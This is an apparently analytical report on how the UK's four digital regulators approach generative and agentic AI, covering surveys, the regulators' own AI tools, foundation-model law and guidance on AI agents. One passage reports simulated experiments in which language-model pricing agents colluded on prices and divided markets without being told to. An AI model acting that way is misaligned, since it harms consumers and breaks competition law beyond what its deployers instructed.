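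Fifty-three percent of firms said they inform users, and DSIT has no comparable figure. The DRCF reported that larger firms were more likely to inform users well, but gave no evidence on whether users notice or understand what firms tell them.

The DRCF's interviewees wanted worked examples and templates more than additional rules. Examples and templates would help firms that already have an AI project, especially their compliance staff, but are less likely to persuade other firms to start one. Of all the businesses in the DSIT survey, 71 percent said they had not identified a use for AI, while 28 percent said that unclear regulation had held them back.

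The DRCF article is more useful on the relationship between buyers and suppliers. Small and medium-sized firms mostly buy generative AI, often get little long-term support and are less likely to insist on information about a system's limits. Experienced negotiators said that the large providers change their contract terms only for very large deals, so a small firm may have to accept risks that a bigger customer could negotiate away. This helps to explain why the firms at the 2024 workshop wanted guidance on transparency, because few of them could expect to get the information by bargaining.

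### How the regulators use generative AI

At the 2026 forum, the regulators' representatives said that using AI themselves builds technical expertise. In June, the DRCF (2026) described six internal sessions at which the four regulators had compared their experience over the previous year. The sessions covered governance, writing prompts, detecting harm to consumers and evaluating AI tools. All four had given staff AI productivity tools.

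One of them, which the DRCF does not name, had linked a language model to an index of approved internal documents. The system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can base its answer on these passages, so it is less likely to invent one, although the DRCF accepts that errors remain.

The CMA built an AI agent that goes through the steps of an online purchase as a customer would and records what it encounters. It can look for drip pricing, in which a seller advertises a low price and then adds compulsory fees before the customer pays. The DRCF says this investment enabled the CMA to open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to 100 others.

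Those numbers match the action the CMA announced on 18 November 2025, after reviewing more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors. The eight included the ticket resale sites StubHub and viagogo and the furniture retailer Wayfair. The announcement did not mention AI, so it is unclear how much of the work the agent did. The CMA had not concluded whether any of the eight had broken the law. The investigations and letters do not show how many problems the agent missed or how many honest sellers it flagged.

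The FCA ran a short trial of language models to find "sludge", meaning design that puts obstacles in consumers' way, such as making a subscription hard to cancel. Staff normally look for it by clicking through websites. The models simulated different kinds of consumers and carried out many audits quickly, but they did not always interpret webpages correctly. They also needed careful prompts to give consistent results, and people still had to check their output.

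The DRCF gives no error rate for the trial and no estimate of the time saved once staff checks are included. If staff repeat every journey, they may save very little time, but if they look only at the pages a model has flagged, they will miss anything the model failed to flag.

Several of the regulators have developed basic frameworks that could produce such figures. Staff write test questions and reference answers, compare a model's answers with the reference answers, and decide whether it passes. The DRCF described the method but published no scores. The FCA did publish a research note on a separate project, whose pilots included asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to simplify financial concepts for consumers.

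According to the DRCF, the test material takes a long time to prepare, and the frameworks work best when the requirements are easy to state. Sludge is a hard case because what counts as sludge depends on the context. Three extra steps before a customer can close an account might be a sensible security measure at a bank and an obstacle at a gym.

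## Joint analysis of the law: foundation models, synthetic media and AI agents

Firms that use other companies' models had told the DRCF that they needed to know more about what they were buying. The ICO and the CMA addressed this in a joint article on 25 March 2025, *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* (Almond and Hayter, 2025), which sets out where the two regulators agree. According to Figueiredo (2025), in *AI foundation models' competition, privacy nexus to be outlined*, an ICO director had promised more a month earlier, saying the paper would tell companies what they had to do to comply with each set of rules.

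### Where competition and data protection law meet

Much of the article concerns how developers release their models. A developer can publish some or all of a model's code, data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or it can keep them private and control access, for example by charging other firms to use the model through an interface. Many models fall in between. Almond and Hayter say that neither the ICO nor the CMA favours one approach, although some businesses believed that one of them did.

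Open and closed models still create different compliance problems. A developer that openly releases a model trained on personal data gives up technical control over its use. It can set licence terms for later users, but must show that these protect people in practice. A developer that keeps its model closed can monitor the interface for misuse. Closed models therefore seem easier to defend under data protection law, while open models lower the barriers that worry the CMA. Almond and Hayter do not treat this as a conflict.

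The two regimes support each other on transparency. People who know how a service uses their data can exercise their data protection rights and compare the service with its rivals. A business that knows how a developer built its model can check its own compliance with both consumer and data protection law. Almond and Hayter want developers of closed models, for example, to tell such businesses about the model, its training data and its risks. They do not say how detailed this information must be, which could weaken a small buyer's position in a negotiation.

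Training data is harder because competition benefits when new developers can get the data that established firms already have, but if that data is personal, sharing it means that more companies process people's information, and each needs a lawful basis. Almond and Hayter argue that data protection law can support fair and proportionate sharing. They would be concerned if businesses interpreted the law too strictly to keep rivals out, but this leaves open when a refusal to share is justified.

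Meta's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025), published the month before, was more direct. In its foreword, Chris Yiu, a public policy director at Meta, called for work to clarify and reduce any conflicts between competition principles and other rules, "especially data protection law", that hold back UK AI companies. Meta has an obvious interest in looser data protection rules, but the conflict is real for a start-up that has no users of its own and must find its training data elsewhere.

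### From synthetic media to agents

In November 2024 the DRCF published a foresight paper on synthetic media, meaning images, video, audio and text that AI has generated or altered. The paper covered potential benefits and harms over the next three to five years.

*The Future of Agentic AI*, published on 31 March 2026, covers the related harm of messages that AI tailors to one person's weaknesses. The DRCF cites research that found such messages significantly more persuasive than traditional advertising, and warns that fraudsters can use the same techniques.

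For the agentic AI paper, specialists from the four regulators met to discuss four possible futures from an earlier ICO report, which differ in how capable agents are and how widely people adopt them. The specialists looked for places where the regulators' powers complement each other and for "regulatory friction", where the powers seem to conflict.

The DRCF defines AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments", and agentic AI as a system of such agents working together. An agent must use information to plan and act, not just look it up. The definition also covers systems without a language model, such as some recommender systems. The DRCF did not intend it as a common definition for all four regulators.

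An agent's technical core consists of one or more AI models and the software that passes data in and out of them. The core lets the agent plan, use other software and remember earlier actions. The agent acts on an outside environment, such as a website or another agent, in a loop. It plans a step, takes it, observes the result and plans again. It usually has an interface through which people can set goals, supervise it and intervene during the loop.

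The DRCF describes five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the system does | Example or status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Only what the user asks at that moment | Summarising a document |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps and proposes actions, which the user carries out | Sorting customer queries before staff take over |
| Operator | Completes a limited task from start to finish once authorised | Submitting an expense claim |
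| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates longer work, but needs approval for high-impact decisions | Mostly theoretical |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Largely theoretical |

In March, the DRCF placed most systems in use at the assistant or operator level, but the technology is changing quickly. On GAIA, a test of tasks that are simple for people but hard for AI assistants, GPT-4 with plugins scored 15 percent in the original 2023 study, compared with 92 percent for humans. By the time of the DRCF's paper, several leading systems scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The DRCF warned that developers can raise their scores by practising on the test, but agents have moved further up the scale since.

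The step from assistant to operator matters most for consumers, because the user of an assistant still takes each action, while an operator may need permission only once.

### A shop assistant under four regulators

The DRCF gives the example of a large UK retailer with an AI customer assistant. The assistant recommends products, handles complaints, books deliveries and starts refunds. It can read customers' purchase histories, apply personalised discounts and change orders within spending limits. It also connects to credit reference agencies, insurers and other agents that adjust prices.

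Data protection law applies because the assistant uses customers' personal data. The retailer must tell customers how it uses their data and use only what each task requires. If the assistant alone decides whether to offer someone credit, the rules on automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects may also apply. The ICO would then expect meaningful human involvement, by someone who can intervene and not just approve the assistant's decisions.

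The FCA becomes involved if the assistant recommends store credit or insurance. The retailer may need FCA authorisation, depending on what the assistant does. It may also have to follow the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm.

Within the CMA's remit, the assistant could break consumer law by obstructing a refund or hiding important information, and the retailer could break it by using unfair contract terms. Competition law could apply if the pricing agents colluded with competitors or exchanged commercially sensitive information with them.

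The case for Ofcom's role is less convincing. Under the Online Safety Act, a service that searches more than one website or database may count as a search service. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content or content harmful to children. The DRCF suggests that the assistant could count as a search service if it checked prices on other retailers' websites, but it also describes the assistant as not offering general comparison across those sites. The DRCF cautions that whether a service counts depends on the facts of each case.

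The search rules are more relevant to an agent that shops around for a consumer. The law firm Ashurst advises businesses to check this risk before launching product comparison agents, research assistants or switching services.

The example shows that one product can fall under several laws, but not what happens when those laws conflict. The DRCF had looked for friction between its members' rules, yet the paper describes very little. One likely source is record-keeping. A retailer needs detailed logs to monitor its assistant and explain the assistant's decisions, but those logs can contain a lot of personal data about customers, and data protection law limits how much of it the retailer may keep.

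### Harder cases

Agents can also combine steps that consumers would normally take one at a time. A shopping agent might collect a consumer's data, choose a product, accept the terms, pay and pass their details to a courier almost at once. Much consumer and data protection law relies on giving people information before they decide, which helps little if they never see the separate decisions. The DRCF recommends clear thresholds at which an agent must ask for approval, and suggests the point of payment as one.

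In several experiments, pricing agents based on language models kept prices above competitive levels although nobody had told them to collude. In another, agents divided markets between themselves. The law firm Lewis Silkin complained in *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) that such findings were "half-buried" in the paper. All the experiments took place in controlled or simulated settings, so they do not show that agents are fixing prices in real markets. Competition law prohibits firms from coordinating their prices, but it is less clear what counts as coordination when two firms' software reaches the same result unprompted.

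When several companies' agents work together, an error by one can spread to the others. Some respondents to the DRCF's call for views cited Moffatt v. Air Canada, a Canadian case in which an airline was held liable for its chatbot's bad advice. That case involved a single company's chatbot, whereas in a chain of agents even the companies may not know which of them controls the data. The DRCF suggests that "transparency agents" could one day keep an audit trail of transactions between agents.

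For 2026/27 the DRCF planned further foresight work on how people interact with digital services, on consumer robots and on everyday life with new technologies. The ICO was preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The FCA planned to report by the end of March 2027 on its AI Live Testing scheme, through which it works with firms as they deploy AI systems. Ofcom was studying AI agents in telecoms and online safety, and the CMA planned to continue horizon scanning and advising businesses.

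### The joint statement and the regulators' guidance

By autumn 2026, large technology companies were launching personal AI agents, which act for consumers by buying things or dealing with businesses. The four regulators responded on 30 October with a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It repeats the foresight paper's position that existing law applies to these agents and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the firm that deploys it. The regulators want firms to be able to answer questions about visibility, authority, data, commercial interests, accountability and redress.

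Commercial interests may be the hardest of these for consumers to judge, because a consumer who asks an agent for the best deal would see only the result. The DRCF warned in the foresight paper that undisclosed partnerships or advertising could influence an agent's choices, and that retailers could design their websites to appeal to agents.

The CMA had already published guidance on accountability in March. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* tells businesses to monitor their agents and fix problems quickly, especially when an agent deals with many people or vulnerable customers. If an agent does something illegal, the business is responsible. According to SCL's *When AI Acts*, this applies even if another company designed or supplied the agent, and fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on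 complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law behind it is.

The guidance is mainly for businesses that use agents to deal with their own customers. A personal AI agent acts for the consumer instead. If it orders the wrong sofa, the shop may have done nothing wrong, and the dispute is between the consumer and the agent's provider. The CMA considered such an agent in a separate policy paper. Ashurst reports that the paper's suggested safeguards include accepting liability for the agent's actions, training it to disclose important information and making it ask for confirmation.

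The legal position is less settled than these safeguards suggest. *AI shopping agents*, by the law firm CMS, says that whether and how UK consumer law applies to such agents is "uncertain and untested". *Spotlight on agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, raises the question of whether an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense. A human agent can make contracts on someone else's behalf, but software has no legal personality. Courts may have to decide whether a consumer must honour a purchase when an AI agent exceeded their instructions.

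The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 23 November, covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Firms must work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how the customer can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and who would be liable if they do.

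Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its AI agent does, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. Activities such as payment services, credit broking and financial advice may require authorisation. Albu reports that the FCA will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and policymakers, which suggests that it has not settled every question.

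### Whether existing law is enough

On 16 November, between the joint statement and the FCA's page, the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, two secretaries of state and the Minister for AI. In the letter, published by the DRCF (2026), they described their joint work and what they expected of firms launching personal AI agents. They also complained that, although some firms had come forward early, engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", according to a passage quoted in Tom Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026).

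The DRCF cannot make firms consult it. Its members can investigate and penalise firms that break their rules, but usually only once a product exists. A firm that consults one regulator and ignores the other three could therefore launch an AI agent before anyone has considered all four regulators' rules together.

The regulators argued in July 2023 that existing law applies to generative AI, and they have a good case that it also applies to agents. However, it may not be sufficient, and the joint statement acknowledges that there may be gaps.

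For example, the ICO has raised with the government the difficulty of training models in line with data protection law. The law plainly applies, but either it or developers' practices may have to change.

In finance, Parliament decides which activities need authorisation, so the FCA cannot extend its protection to every agent that discusses money. People who take investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot already have no formal route to redress, and an agent that can also act on its advice could increase their losses. In July, *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, reported that the FCA was calling for tougher AI rules because of agentic banking. That call is hard to reconcile with the view that existing law is enough.

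*Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), a headline from the news service MLex, seems to go further. But the article summarised a DRCF post from April that mainly reported firms' views, so it is weak evidence that the regulators themselves consider the law inadequate.

Loosemore, who helped set up the Government Digital Service, praises the regulators but criticises the government. As far as he knows, nobody senior in government has published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. He argues that if ministers wait, large technology companies will set the rules in their own interests. Rules made for shopping, he says, will not suit public services, where mistakes can do much more harm.

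The government has to decide whether someone's AI agent may apply for a benefit or file a tax return, and what happens if it makes a mistake on the form. The four regulators can do little about this, although the ICO oversees how public bodies use personal data.
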